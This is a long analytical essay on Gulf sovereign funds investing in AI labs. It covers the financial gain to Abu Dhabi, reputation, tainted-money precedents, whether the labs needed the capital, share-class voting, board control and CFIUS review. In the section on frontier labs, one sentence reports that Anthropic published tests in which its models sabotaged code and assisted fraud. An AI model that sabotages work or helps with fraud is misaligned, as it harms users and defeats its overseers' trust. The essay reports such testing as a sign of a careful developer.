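Abu Dhabi's main state funds held roughly $1.7 trillion in 2025, according to the research firm Global SWF, cited in Khaleej Times' *Mubadala assets hit $385b as UAE sovereign funds boost global clout*. MGX's gain of about $20 billion is about 1.2% of that. If the funds earn 5% a year, they make that much about every twelve weeks.

The gain looks larger compared with the emirate's budget. Aletihad (2026) reports that the rating agency S&P expects the government to spend about 300 billion dirhams, or $82 billion, a year. $20 billion would cover about three months of that spending.

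But Abu Dhabi can't spend this gain yet and may not own all of it. Many of Anthropic's earlier shareholders can't sell yet, and The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) says their shares will become available in stages around the company's first earnings reports. Part of the gain may belong to outside investors, because some of the Anthropic shares may be held by MGX's $49 billion fund. MGX raised that money in Asia, Europe, the Middle East and North America, according to NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund*.

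Even if Abu Dhabi received every dollar, it probably couldn't do much more than it can now. Zawya reports that another rating agency, Fitch, estimates the emirate's net foreign assets at 291% of its annual economic output, against a median of 45% for similarly rated governments. The emirate's main shortages are of advanced chips and skilled engineers. MGX's gain grew by around $10 billion between 24 November and 3 December, but that increase is unlikely to have let the Emirati government do anything it couldn't do before.

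The war with Iran made Abu Dhabi's finances a little tighter than usual in 2026. Excluding investment income from ADIA, the government's largest fund, Fitch expected a deficit of 2.2% of output, the first since 2020, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi ranks among lowest debt globally, rated at ‘AA’*. With that income included, Fitch still expected a surplus.

A critic may object that this reasoning favours the wrong dictators. If a gain matters less the richer its recipient is, a lab should turn away a poor tyrant, who might need the money to pay his soldiers, and accept a rich one. That does follow from the no-added-power rule, and it isn't absurd, since the poor tyrant's soldiers would be more dangerous with the money. But it won't satisfy someone who thinks, like Ross, that wrongdoers shouldn't prosper. The complicity and title arguments also don't depend on the size of the gain.

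The critic can also point out that today's percentage may not last. If Anthropic became ten times as valuable, a $25 billion stake would be worth $250 billion, or about 15% of what Abu Dhabi's main funds hold now. This would matter most if AI companies came to earn much of the world's income while oil revenue declined. MGX also owns part of OpenAI and xAI, so it doesn't need to guess which lab will win. The argument that its gain is small therefore holds only if AI turns out to be less important than the labs expect, so it is awkward for a lab to make.

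### Reputation

MGX makes good use of its connection with Anthropic. After the listing, its spokesperson told Fitzgerald that the offering significantly validated the firm's strategy. A month earlier, the Emirati state news agency had reported in *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s third board meeting of 2026* that MGX's board was pleased to be "among the largest and most successful backers" of the leading AI companies. When MGX joined the May round, it said the money would support safety research, according to Varghese. Funding such research is attractive for a firm whose chairman faces allegations of spying on dissidents.

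Anthropic helps a little by naming its investors. The announcement of the May round, which GIC (2026) also published, lists MGX among the "significant investors", alongside Fidelity, Blackstone and T. Rowe Price. The list is alphabetical and contains no praise, but a reader who had never heard of MGX would assume it was just another large fund.

This sort of reputation is useful to MGX, which wants other institutions to trust it with their money. It beat its $45 billion fundraising target by $4 billion a few weeks after the May round. Those institutions probably cared more about its access to popular companies than about its moral character. But that access can also discourage questions about its character, because a pension fund that wants a share of the next round has a reason not to ask much about the chairman.

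There is less evidence that the investment has improved the Emirati government's image with the public. Most people who use Claude have probably never heard of MGX. Owning shares in an AI lab doesn't put a state's name on shirts or win it grateful fans, as buying a football club does. The investment has also brought bad publicity. In 2026, The Intercept described Emirati torture and surveillance at length because Anthropic had taken MGX's money. So the no-respectability rule counts against these deals, but mainly because they make the government more respectable to investors and officials.

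### Knowledge and early access

A shareholder can learn things that a security service would find more useful than money. Before a private company sells shares, it usually shows large investors its finances and some of its plans. An investor in three competing labs can compare what each one tells it. Peng Xiao, who runs G42, attends MGX's board meetings, so what MGX learns could easily reach G42. MGX also develops AI agents on an in-house platform called MaGiX, which is meant to improve its investment decisions.

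A shareholder who knows that a lab plans to double its computing capacity still doesn't know how to train its next model, though. There is no public evidence that any of the labs has given a Gulf shareholder model weights or training methods. Anthropic's listing further limits what shareholders can learn privately, because American securities rules generally forbid a listed company to give selected shareholders important unpublished information.

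Early access to models would be a more valuable favour. Some of the newest models can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and a government that got one a few months before everybody else could do a lot of spying with it. The nearest thing to evidence of early access is the DNS records that The Intercept found for G42 and MGX. A company often adds such a record to prove to a software supplier that it owns a web domain, after which its employees can sign in with their work accounts.

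The Intercept says only that there is "reason to believe" the two companies have deployed Claude. The records don't show which models the staff can use, and they don't suggest that shareholders get special treatment, since any business customer might make the same change. If G42 does use Claude, Anthropic has more reason under the no-added-power rule to worry about that than about MGX's shares, because a surveillance company can do more with a good model than with another billion dollars.

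### Tainted money

Churches and universities argued about money from wrongdoers long before AI labs did. In 1905 the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller gave $100,000 to the Congregationalists' board of foreign missions. Washington Gladden, an Ohio minister and one of the denomination's leaders, wanted the board to refuse. He believed that Rockefeller had built Standard Oil by crushing his competitors unfairly, and that accepting his gifts would honour him and make it harder for the church to condemn his methods. The board's defenders said that the money would do good wherever it came from, and that they couldn't investigate every donor. That defence looked worse when it came out that the board's own officers had asked Rockefeller for the gift, but the board kept the money.

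Gladden's worry about silence applies fairly directly to the labs, and so does the embarrassment about who asked whom. According to ServerNews, Amodei met MGX in October 2025, during a tour of the Middle East, to discuss raising more money.

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig returned to the question in a 2019 essay, *On Joi and MIT*. His friend Joi Ito, the director of MIT's Media Lab, had accepted money from Jeffrey Epstein after Epstein's conviction for a sex offence. Lessig distinguished donors whose fortune comes from their wrongdoing, such as a family that got rich by selling addictive drugs, from criminals who made their money some other way. He thought a university that takes money from either should take it only anonymously, so that the donor can't use the gift to repair his name. But he concluded that accepting Epstein's money had been a mistake even anonymously, because the secret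 was bound to come out and would hurt people at the lab when it did.

Lessig's remedy is almost the opposite of what Anthropic does. Anthropic names most of its large investors but keeps the amounts private, so MGX gets the credit and the public can't tell how much it invested. Complete anonymity would be worse, because people need to know which governments own part of a powerful company. A lab could address most of Lessig's concern by listing state investors and the amounts in a plain register and leaving them out of its celebratory announcements.

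Anonymity also wouldn't remove an investor's financial benefit. A donor who expects nothing back ends up poorer and can gain only honour, gratitude and perhaps some influence, and an anonymous gift brings him no public honour. An investor expects to profit whether or not anyone knows his name, and he gains each time the lab does well for as long as he keeps the shares. Critics can therefore object to MGX profiting from its investment, an objection Gladden couldn't make to Rockefeller's gift.

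The investor is easier to deal with than a donor in one respect. People who receive a gift often feel that they owe the donor something unspecified. A lab that has sold shares at a fair price has already given the buyer what he paid for, so it owes him no gratitude.

A sale of shares is much harder to undo than a gift. The missionaries could have sent Rockefeller his $100,000 back. If Anthropic came to regret selling shares to MGX, it would have to persuade MGX to sell them back, presumably at the market price, which would turn MGX's paper gain into cash.

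## Whether the labs needed the money

A lab that sells shares to MGX has a better excuse if it could not have paid for its models any other way. Amodei made the weaker claim that staying at the frontier would be "substantially harder" without Gulf capital. Frontier labs certainly need enormous sums, but a lab that needs $13 billion doesn't necessarily need any of it to come from Qatar, and it may lose very little by replacing one investor with another.

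It is fair to judge Amodei first on what he could have known in July 2025, because Anthropic's revenue and appeal to investors grew enormously afterwards.

### Anthropic's position in July 2025

Anthropic was growing quickly but was still fairly small. Mediafax's *Anthropic explodează*, citing Reuters, reports that its annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) rose from $2 billion at the end of March to $3 billion at the end of May. Its actual revenue for the first half of the year was $1.16 billion, and Financial Express gives an operating loss of $2.14 billion for the same months. Computing and infrastructure alone cost $2.33 billion, about twice its revenue, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

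Anthropic's cash and short-term investments in the middle of 2025 can be estimated at roughly $13 billion. It ended the year with $20.28 billion, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO: $42 billion loss, $2 trillion valuation?*. In the second half, it had raised $13 billion in its September round and made an operating loss of about $5.9 billion. The mid-year figure would be lower if other investors also paid in during those months. At the second-half rate of loss, $13 billion would have lasted about a year, so Anthropic did need a lot of new money from somebody.

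Amodei had good reason to worry about being outspent, because Anthropic's rivals had much more money. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reportedly in talks to raise $10B in new funding* (2025) reports that OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025 and another $8.3 billion around the start of August, while xAI raised $10 billion in July. Anthropic had raised $14.3 billion since its founding, about a third of what OpenAI raised in March.

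He had much less reason to think that only the Gulf could help. Investment in American start-ups was 75.6% higher in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, according to PitchBook figures in cash.ch's *Bewertung von KI-Firma Anthropic bei 183 Milliarden Dollar*. Anthropic's plans were also fairly modest. In March it had signalled that it would raise $5.5 billion over the whole year, and by the summer investors were already interested in a round valuing it at more than $100 billion, as The Decoder reported.

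Anthropic's 2025 funding round is the best evidence on whether the labs needed the money. In mid-August the company was seeking $3 billion to $5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears Funding at $170 Billion Valuation* (2025). The American firm Iconiq was leading the round and was expected to invest about $1 billion. A week later the target had doubled to $10 billion because of strong demand. In September Anthropic closed the round at $13 billion, which Bloomberg's *Anthropic Completes New Funding Round at $183 Billion Value* (2025) calls "a larger-than-expected haul".

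QIA was one of many investors in Anthropic's $13 billion round and neither led nor co-led it. If QIA invested $1 billion, as much as Bloomberg expected from Iconiq, Anthropic would still have raised $12 billion without it, even if nobody had taken its place. A month before, Anthropic had been seeking at most $5 billion. Some of the strong demand may have come from QIA, but its absence would have brought the round back down to $5 billion only if it had supplied $8 billion.

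But Amodei was probably thinking further ahead. He expected training to keep getting more expensive, and few investors could put in billions repeatedly. If a company turned QIA away in 2025, QIA might refuse to invest in 2027, when the company might need $50 billion and markets might be weak. On this view, Gulf money was a kind of insurance. That is a more reasonable argument than saying Anthropic needed the money immediately, but Anthropic could have waited until other investors began to refuse.

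### How the money turned out

Other investors were willing to fund Anthropic, which had raised $141.1 billion since its founding by 30 June 2026. According to Mint, it held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, a total of $131.7 billion, or 93% of all the money it had raised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that "Anthropic has spent very little money." Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, point out that the company earned more than $1 billion in interest in six months.

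The 93% is a little misleading, because $95 billion of the total came from the February and May rounds and Anthropic had barely had time to spend it. But the Gulf funds' share of the money wasn't decisive. Suppose QIA and MGX had supplied a fifth of the September, February and May rounds, an estimate that is probably far too high. Without that money, Anthropic would still have had about $110 billion at the end of June.

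Anthropic clearly had other buyers by the time of its public offering in November. Investors ordered more than $615 billion of shares, and over half of the nearly 1,200 firms that bid got none, according to Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock Ends Lower*. Anthropic's bankers could have sold MGX's allocation to other investors at the same price.

Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion after fees from the offering and the private sale to its suppliers, including proceeds from the extra shares that the banks had an option to buy. Zinner points out that Google and AMD had already promised to provide $12.5 billion of this later, so the sale added somewhat less to Anthropic's resources than the headline figure. Even so, Business Today reported that Selby, a managing partner at Peter Thiel's family office, wondered why a company with so much cash was listing at all.

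The main reason to think Anthropic needed the money is its computing bill of roughly $900 billion, though Mowshowitz and the New York Times each counted nearer $800 billion. Anthropic can exit some of these contracts, but it has to pay for the rest whether or not it uses the chips. Zinner puts the amount due in the twelve months after September 2026 at $70.7 billion, and Business Today puts the amount due by 2030 at more than $450 billion.

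Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s Cash Pile Tops Amazon And Nvidia Combined After Record IPO* puts the company's cash and investments after the sale at $237.2 billion. That is three times the first year's bill but only about half of what it owes by 2030. The other $213 billion or so has to come from customers or more investment. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic IPO orders hit nearly 7 times shares on offer*. If its revenue stopped growing, the remaining bill would take about three-quarters of that revenue until the end of 2030, leaving the rest for staff and all other costs. If revenue doubled, the bill would be much easier to manage. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may need more financing "sooner than expected", according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*.

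So Anthropic had a use for the $131.7 billion. But these commitments don't show that it needed Gulf investors in particular, since a billion dollars from Fidelity buys the same chips. The commitments also resulted partly from the fundraising. Anthropic chose to sign the contracts, and suppliers probably wouldn't have promised so much computing power to a company with $10 billion in the bank. A lab that raises more can order more, and it then needs the money to pay for those orders.

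### Whose money would have replaced it

The largest alternative source was the big technology companies, whose money also comes with obligations. Amazon has agreed to invest up to $20 billion in Anthropic on top of its earlier $13 billion, and Google has committed up to $40 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia promised Anthropic up to $15 billion between them, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025).

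These companies sell computing power to Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Claude and build competing models. Sales through their cloud marketplaces made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. A lab in that position might well prefer a shareholder who wants only a financial return. This is perhaps the best practical reason to take money from QIA, and Amodei could have emphasized it more.

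But it is a reason to want investors who aren't suppliers. Anthropic had plenty that were neither chip sellers nor governments, including Iconiq, Fidelity, Lightspeed, Blackstone and Coatue, which all joined the September 2025 round.

### What refusing would have cost

If a company loses an investor, it can raise less money or raise the same amount from others, perhaps at a lower price, which would mean selling a larger stake.

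In February 2026 Anthropic sold 7.9% of the company for $30 billion. The first row of the table shows that sale, and the other rows show what share it would have sold if refusing MGX had lowered the valuation.

| Post-money valuation | Share sold for $30bn | What an old 10% holder would keep |
|---|---|---|
| $380bn (actual) | 7.9% | 9.21% |
| $365bn (hypothetical) | 8.2% | 9.18% |
| $350bn (hypothetical) | 8.6% | 9.14% |

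At a $350 billion valuation, the new investors would have received an extra 0.7% of Anthropic, worth about $2.6 billion at February's price and about $8 billion at the price of the November offering. Anthropic would still have had the same $30 billion to spend on training. Its existing shareholders, including its founders and employees, would have borne the cost, because each would have owned a slightly smaller fraction of the company. Refusing this investor would therefore have made them a little less rich, but it would not have kept Anthropic from staying at the frontier.

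A fall to $350 billion is also probably too pessimistic. It would value the company at $320 billion before the new money, less than the roughly $350 billion that CNBC reported in November 2025. (That earlier $350 billion was a real valuation and has nothing to do with the one in the table.)

Anthropic apparently met the extra demand from investors in both rounds mostly by selling more shares, rather than by charging more for them. The valuation under discussion in August 2025 was $170 billion. The round closed at $183 billion including the $13 billion raised, which values the existing shares at $170 billion. If the August figure also excluded the new money, the share price didn't change while the round grew from $5 billion or less to $13 billion. The same seems true of February's round, where subtracting the $30 billion raised leaves $350 billion, about what CNBC had reported three months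 earlier.

If so, refusing one fund would have made the round a bit smaller without changing the price. If MGX put $900 million into the February round, in line with Bloomberg's report, and nobody replaced it, Anthropic would have lost the money for about 18 days of computing at its average rate in the first half of 2026. If MGX put in $3 billion, the loss would have been about two months' worth. Anthropic had more investors than it had room for, so it could probably have replaced most of either sum.

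This arithmetic leaves out an investor's effect on other investors. Most investors in a large round can't examine the company as closely as the lead investor does, so they are partly reassured when the lead has checked the accounts and agreed a price. If the lead pulls out, others may wonder what it found, and the company could lose much more money than the lead itself would have invested.

That risk was small for Anthropic. Iconiq led the 2025 round with two American co-leads, and MGX was only one of several co-leads in February. An investor who leaves after seeing the accounts also sends a worse signal than a company that turns one down on principle, which mostly shows that it doesn't need the money. After Anthropic made it known in early 2024 that it would not accept Saudi money, its valuation rose from $18.4 billion to $61.5 billion in about a year. The refusal surely didn't cause the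 rise, but it doesn't seem to have scared off investors.

Anthropic and its bankers have better evidence, but it is not public. The order book for each round would show how much every investor offered, at what price, and how many Anthropic cut back or turned away. Messages between the lead investors would show whether any of them cared if QIA or MGX took part. If several large investors had made their own money conditional on a Gulf fund joining, refusing Gulf money would have meant losing theirs too, but nothing published suggests that any of them did.

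### OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI has a better claim than Anthropic to have needed Gulf money, because it loses much more. In 2025 it spent about $21 billion more than it took in, while Anthropic had an operating loss of $8 billion. In late 2025 OpenAI forecast an operating loss of $74 billion for 2028, the year Anthropic expected to make a profit, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*. In 2026 OpenAI raised its projected spending on computing power to around $750 billion through 2030.

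OpenAI's March 2026 round was correspondingly large. It raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), which means that OpenAI sold about 14% of itself at once. One investor is harder to replace in a round of that size, because most of the firms that can invest very large sums are already in it. If MGX had supplied $10 billion, to use an illustrative figure, the other investors would have had to put in 9% more to replace it. They might have done so, but this is less clear than in Anthropic's case, where investors were queueing to invest.

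OpenAI also can't yet sell shares to the public. Altman said it had delayed its listing to deal with safety concerns. Until it lists, it depends on a limited group of private investors, and MGX has been one of the most regular.

Still, OpenAI's losses follow partly from its own ambitious plans. It has chosen to spend three-quarters of a trillion dollars, so it needs money from almost every possible investor. We would need to know how much MGX has invested to say whether OpenAI could have done without MGX's money.

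xAI is harder to judge because it has been part of SpaceX since February 2026. Before the merger it relied on outside investors, and HUMAIN's $3 billion was a substantial sum next to the $20 billion xAI raised in January. The combined company was worth $1.25 trillion, and SpaceX went on to raise $86 billion in its June offering. HUMAIN's investment is about 3.5% of that. If xAI needed Saudi money at all, it needed it for a few months.

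xAI doesn't seem short of computing power either, since SpaceX now rents a great deal of it to Anthropic. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX's AI business up to $120.5 billion through 2029, though either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. At that rate HUMAIN's $3 billion is about a month's rent. So a growing part of Anthropic's spending goes to a rival in which Saudi Arabia owns a stake, whatever Anthropic decides about its own shareholders.

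Staying at the frontier is expensive for every lab. Even Google, which has advertising profits to draw on, announced plans to raise $80 billion for AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). But of the three labs that took Gulf money, only OpenAI can plausibly claim that it would have struggled without it, and that claim is unproven.

### Whether Anthropic should be at the frontier

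Amodei's argument also holds only if the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier. If it isn't, refusing the money would have been better, even if Anthropic badly needed it.

Anthropic argues that by staying at the frontier it can study the strongest models and influence rivals and lawmakers. Its case starts from the belief that somebody will build very powerful AI soon, whatever Anthropic does. Given that, it seems better for some of the leading developers to be worried about it. Anthropic has published tests in which its own models sabotaged code and assisted fraud, which a less careful company might have kept quiet.

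Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, somewhat supports the claim about influence. He called for outside evaluators to work inside the labs, for the industry to coordinate on how fast it moves, and for governments to cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Altman probably wouldn't have made that pledge if an academic had written the same essay, though the pledge matters only if OpenAI follows through.

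Critics reply that each new lab founded out of worry about AI speeds up the race by adding a competitor. OpenAI's founders didn't trust Google to develop AI alone. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and thought they could be more careful, and Musk started xAI because he didn't trust OpenAI.

Anthropic's own plans give this reply some support. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it will lose to its rivals if it fails. That is nearly the opposite of a slow and careful approach. TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* reports that Altman warned at a conference in November that the race could encourage excessive risk-taking, and questioned whether either company really understands the other's safety practices. Altman is not neutral, but he is well placed to know what the competition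 is like from the inside.

How much Anthropic speeds up the race depends on what the other labs would do without it. They would certainly keep going. Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI in late 2025 in response to a new model from Google. A lab in first place adds more pressure than one in fourth, which probably adds little, and by June 2026 Axios put Anthropic in the lead. Anthropic's success since the memo has therefore strengthened both sides of the argument, because the company has more influence over its rivals than it had in 2025 and also gives them more reason to hurry.

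A lab could also fall behind the leader without leaving the race. If it were six months behind, it could still do most of the same safety research and would still have a voice in Washington. It might have less influence over OpenAI, and it would probably lose some customers and researchers. But if most of the benefit comes from being near the front, the premise doesn't justify taking every available dollar to be at the very front.

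Amodei can consistently call for every lab to slow down and refuse to be the only one who does, just as a country can propose disarmament without disarming first. According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus makes clear that Anthropic won't slow down by itself, apart from admitting the evaluators. In 2025 Amodei wanted Gulf capital so that Anthropic could match its rivals. If they all agreed to a common pace, each would need less capital and could more easily turn down a fund like MGX.

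The money already raised makes such an agreement harder to keep. Anthropic has promised to pay its suppliers more than $450 billion by 2030, and most of that is due even if the chips sit unused. It could use some of the chips to serve customers instead of training new models. But to make those payments, it needs its revenue to keep growing quickly, and AI companies' revenue has mostly come from releasing better models.

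## Whether the investors gain influence over the labs

A Gulf fund that owns 1% or 2% of a lab can't control it by voting, but small shareholders have rarely relied on their votes for influence. They may get a board seat, see unpublished figures, sign a separate contract with the company, supply something it needs, suggest that they might invest more, or threaten to sell their shares. Anthropic has published enough about its structure to rule out some of these possibilities, but OpenAI and xAI have published less.

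### Votes

Anthropic has five classes of shares, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote, divided among all the shares | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (a single share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
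| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (a single share) | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mostly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on a few matters | No |

MGX's share of the vote can be estimated from what Amazon owns. Asianet Newsable reports that Amazon has 1.92 billion Class N shares. According to the same outlet's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*, Amazon's holding is 33.9% of that class and 14.7% of all Anthropic's stock, which implies about 7.4 billion Class A shares. If MGX owns 257 million of them, as it would if its stake cost $5 billion, its share of the general vote is:

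257 million ÷ 7.4 billion × 49.9% = 1.7%

The founders' share has about 30 times as many votes. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes. That is true even if they all vote the same way.

Each founder gets one vote on how to use the founders' share, according to Financial Express, so any four of the seven can decide. If most of them can't agree, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. If fewer than three founders remain for 90 consecutive days, their special share, and with it their majority, disappears after a 450-day transition, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. MGX would then have about 3.5% of the general vote, on the same assumptions.

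Because the founders hold a majority, a minority investor can't outvote them. This doesn't protect Anthropic against soft power, since the founders can still choose to do what the investor wants.

### Board seats

A director sees confidential plans and helps decide whether to replace the chief executive, so a board seat gives an investor far more influence than 1.7% of the vote does. MGX takes board seats at some companies. For example, one of its executives joined the board of TikTok's American business when MGX bought 15% of it in January 2026.

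To get a seat on Anthropic's board, MGX would have to persuade either the founders or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The Trust elects four of the seven directors, and the other three are elected by general vote. Shareholders have no vote on who becomes a trustee. Zinner reports that existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote and that trustees serve renewable one-year terms. The four current trustees are the head of a health charity, the head of a Washington think tank, a former Federal Reserve chairman and a Harvard physicist.

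The Trust had less power when the Gulf funds first invested. Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes that its appointees became a majority of the board only in April 2026. By then QIA had invested twice, and MGX had co-led the February round. AI Lab Watch, a site that monitors the labs' safety practices, had complained earlier that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic hadn't published the details. A fund with a 1% or 2% stake would still have needed the support of many other stockholders to do either. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust, which gives the Gulf funds no role.

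The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors and can remove them. It kept this power in the restructuring of October 2025, which left it with about 26% of the company and Microsoft with about 27%. MGX therefore can't elect a director, and no director is known to represent it. One director, Adebayo Ogunlesi, does have a business relationship with MGX. He joined OpenAI's board in January 2025 and runs Global Infrastructure Partners, a BlackRock company that was one of MGX's partners in buying Aligned Data Centers. Nothing suggests that he represents MGX at OpenAI.

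xAI's investors now own shares in SpaceX. Before the merger Elon Musk held nearly four-fifths of SpaceX's votes, and neither the merger nor the listing came close to ending his control. HUMAIN's $3 billion became roughly a quarter of one per cent of the combined company. If the Saudis have any influence over xAI, they have it because Musk wants something from them.

### The large shareholders and risks in Anthropic's prospectus

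Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic disclosed only two significant shareholders, Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, and left out investors that owned less than 5% and weren't selling in the offering. Anthropic doesn't appear to name the Gulf funds MGX or QIA, so each probably owns less than 5%.

Press coverage of the filing's 93 pages of risks doesn't mention state shareholders either. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* and Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* concentrate on models that act on their own, misuse and legal trouble. CBS News also mentions hackers who work for foreign states. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) covers the risks related to China, such as new restrictions on serving Chinese-linked customers. Reporters could have missed a sentence about Gulf funds in 93 pages, but any such sentence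 evidently wasn't prominent.

Anthropic was more open about the risks from investors that are also its suppliers. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), which describes a confidential draft, reports that the company acknowledged that relying on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and reduce its access to computing power. As a supplier, Amazon can do Anthropic much more harm than MGX can, even without any votes.

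### Information and side agreements

Large investors in a private company usually negotiate a right to regular financial statements, and often a right to buy enough shares in each later funding round to keep their percentage stake. These rights normally end when the company lists its shares. MGX probably still has some of them at OpenAI and has probably lost any it had at Anthropic, but none of the labs has published its terms with a Gulf fund.

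An investor can also ask for a separate contract promising, for example, an office in its capital or first refusal on a new data centre. A contract can give a shareholder many more rights, as it has with Anthropic's suppliers. Zinner explains that their contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on promised financing, which deliveries release money and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. He adds that these rights aren't evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

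No such contract between Anthropic and a Gulf fund is public. Securities rules require a listed company to disclose contracts that are important to its business, as well as large dealings with shareholders who own more than 5% of it. A modest promise to a smaller shareholder could therefore stay secret. The board or a determined executive could block such a promise, but outsiders wouldn't know.

OpenAI and xAI have openly combined investment with other business. Mubadala, which co-founded MGX, is also an OpenAI customer, and HUMAIN agreed to build a data centre with xAI before buying shares in the company. Neither lab has published the full contracts.

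### Future money, data centres and the threat to sell

Of the ways investors could gain influence, the prospect of another investment worried Amodei most. QIA plans to invest $500 billion in the United States over ten years, according to Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic’s record $13B funding round* (2025).

A lab's best protection against an investor's influence is having other willing investors. Anthropic has had plenty, and Anthropic and SpaceX can now both sell new shares to the public. OpenAI is more exposed because it is still private and loses more money.

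A lab that trains or runs its models in an investor's data centres has another reason to avoid a dispute with that investor, whose government could turn off the power. How much this matters depends on how easily the lab could move the work. OpenAI put its total computing capacity in 2025 at about 1.9 gigawatts, so the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would be roughly a tenth of that. Losing that capacity would hurt OpenAI but wouldn't shut down ChatGPT. Anthropic isn't known to rent any data centres from Gulf investors.

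A shareholder can also threaten to sell. If MGX owns 257 million Anthropic shares, about a quarter of the number sold in the public offering, selling them all at once would probably push the price down. A lower price would annoy employees, who are partly paid in shares, and make it more expensive to raise money. But MGX would lose billions of dollars by carrying out the threat, and other investors could buy the shares cheaply. The threat is weaker still at OpenAI, where shareholders can't sell to whomever they like, and it hardly matters at SpaceX, because HUMAIN's stake is so small.

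### What the US government reviews

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, reviews foreign investments for national security risk. For a Gulf fund that wants to buy part of a lab, the rules work roughly like this:

1. **Control.** CFIUS can review any investment that would let a foreign investor decide important matters at an American company. A stake of 10% or less is outside this rule if the investor is genuinely passive.
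2. **Special rights.** Since 2020 CFIUS has also been able to review smaller stakes in companies that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The investor must be getting a board or observer seat, access to non-public technical information, or a say in certain sensitive decisions beyond its vote as a shareholder. A frontier lab probably counts as one of these companies, because of its technology or the data it holds about users.
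3. **Filing.** Most filings are voluntary. An investor has to file if a foreign government owns at least 49% of it and it is acquiring 25% or more of the votes in one of these sensitive companies. It may also have to file for a smaller stake that gives it control or special rights, if the company's technology would need an export licence to reach it. A compulsory filing is due at least 30 days before the deal closes.
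4. **Decision.** CFIUS has 30 days to assess a short filing. A full review takes up to 45 days, and an investigation can add another 45 or slightly more. The committee can clear the deal, impose conditions or refer it to the president, who has 15 days to decide whether to block it. It can also review a completed deal that nobody filed.

"Technical information" doesn't include a company's financial results, so a fund can study a lab's accounts without triggering a review. An investment with none of the special rights is almost exactly what Amodei called "purely financial". Labs have a practical reason to keep Gulf stakes passive, besides any moral one, because the deals can then close without a review.

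CFIUS has intervened over minority stakes in AI companies. In 2023 Bloomberg reported that CFIUS had made Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by Saudi Aramco, sell its shares in Rain, a small AI chip company that Sam Altman had also backed. In 2024 CFIUS reviewed G42's investment in Cerebras, a larger chip company, and the review delayed Cerebras's stock-market listing. G42 agreed to take non-voting shares, and Cerebras announced in March 2025 that CFIUS had cleared the deal. Cerebras had warned investors about its dependence on G42, which provided 87% of its revenue in the first half of 2024. It is worrying for a company to depend this heavily on a customer that is also a shareholder, but Anthropic's known ties to the Gulf are far weaker.

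The Trump administration wants to speed up approval for favoured investors. In February 2025 the president ordered a fast track for investors from allied and partner countries, provided they limit their ties to China. The Treasury said that May that it would create a portal where investors could supply information before filing, and in early 2026 it asked for comments on a "Known Investor" programme. Gulf funds would be natural candidates, since they invest often and have wanted faster approval. But the programme would make little difference to a passive 1% stake, which generally needs no approval.

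CFIUS reviews foreign investments for national security risk. It doesn't consider whether the money was stolen, whether the investor's government tortures people or whether the lab will become reluctant to criticise that government. Its proceedings are confidential, so outsiders don't know whether it examined any of the Gulf investments in the three labs.

There is also some reason to doubt that the administration would be strict with MGX. In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that, four days before Trump's second inauguration, a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had signed a deal to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, for $500 million. The White House denied that the president had a conflict of interest, and no evidence has emerged that the deal affected a CFIUS decision.

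### Research on sovereign wealth funds

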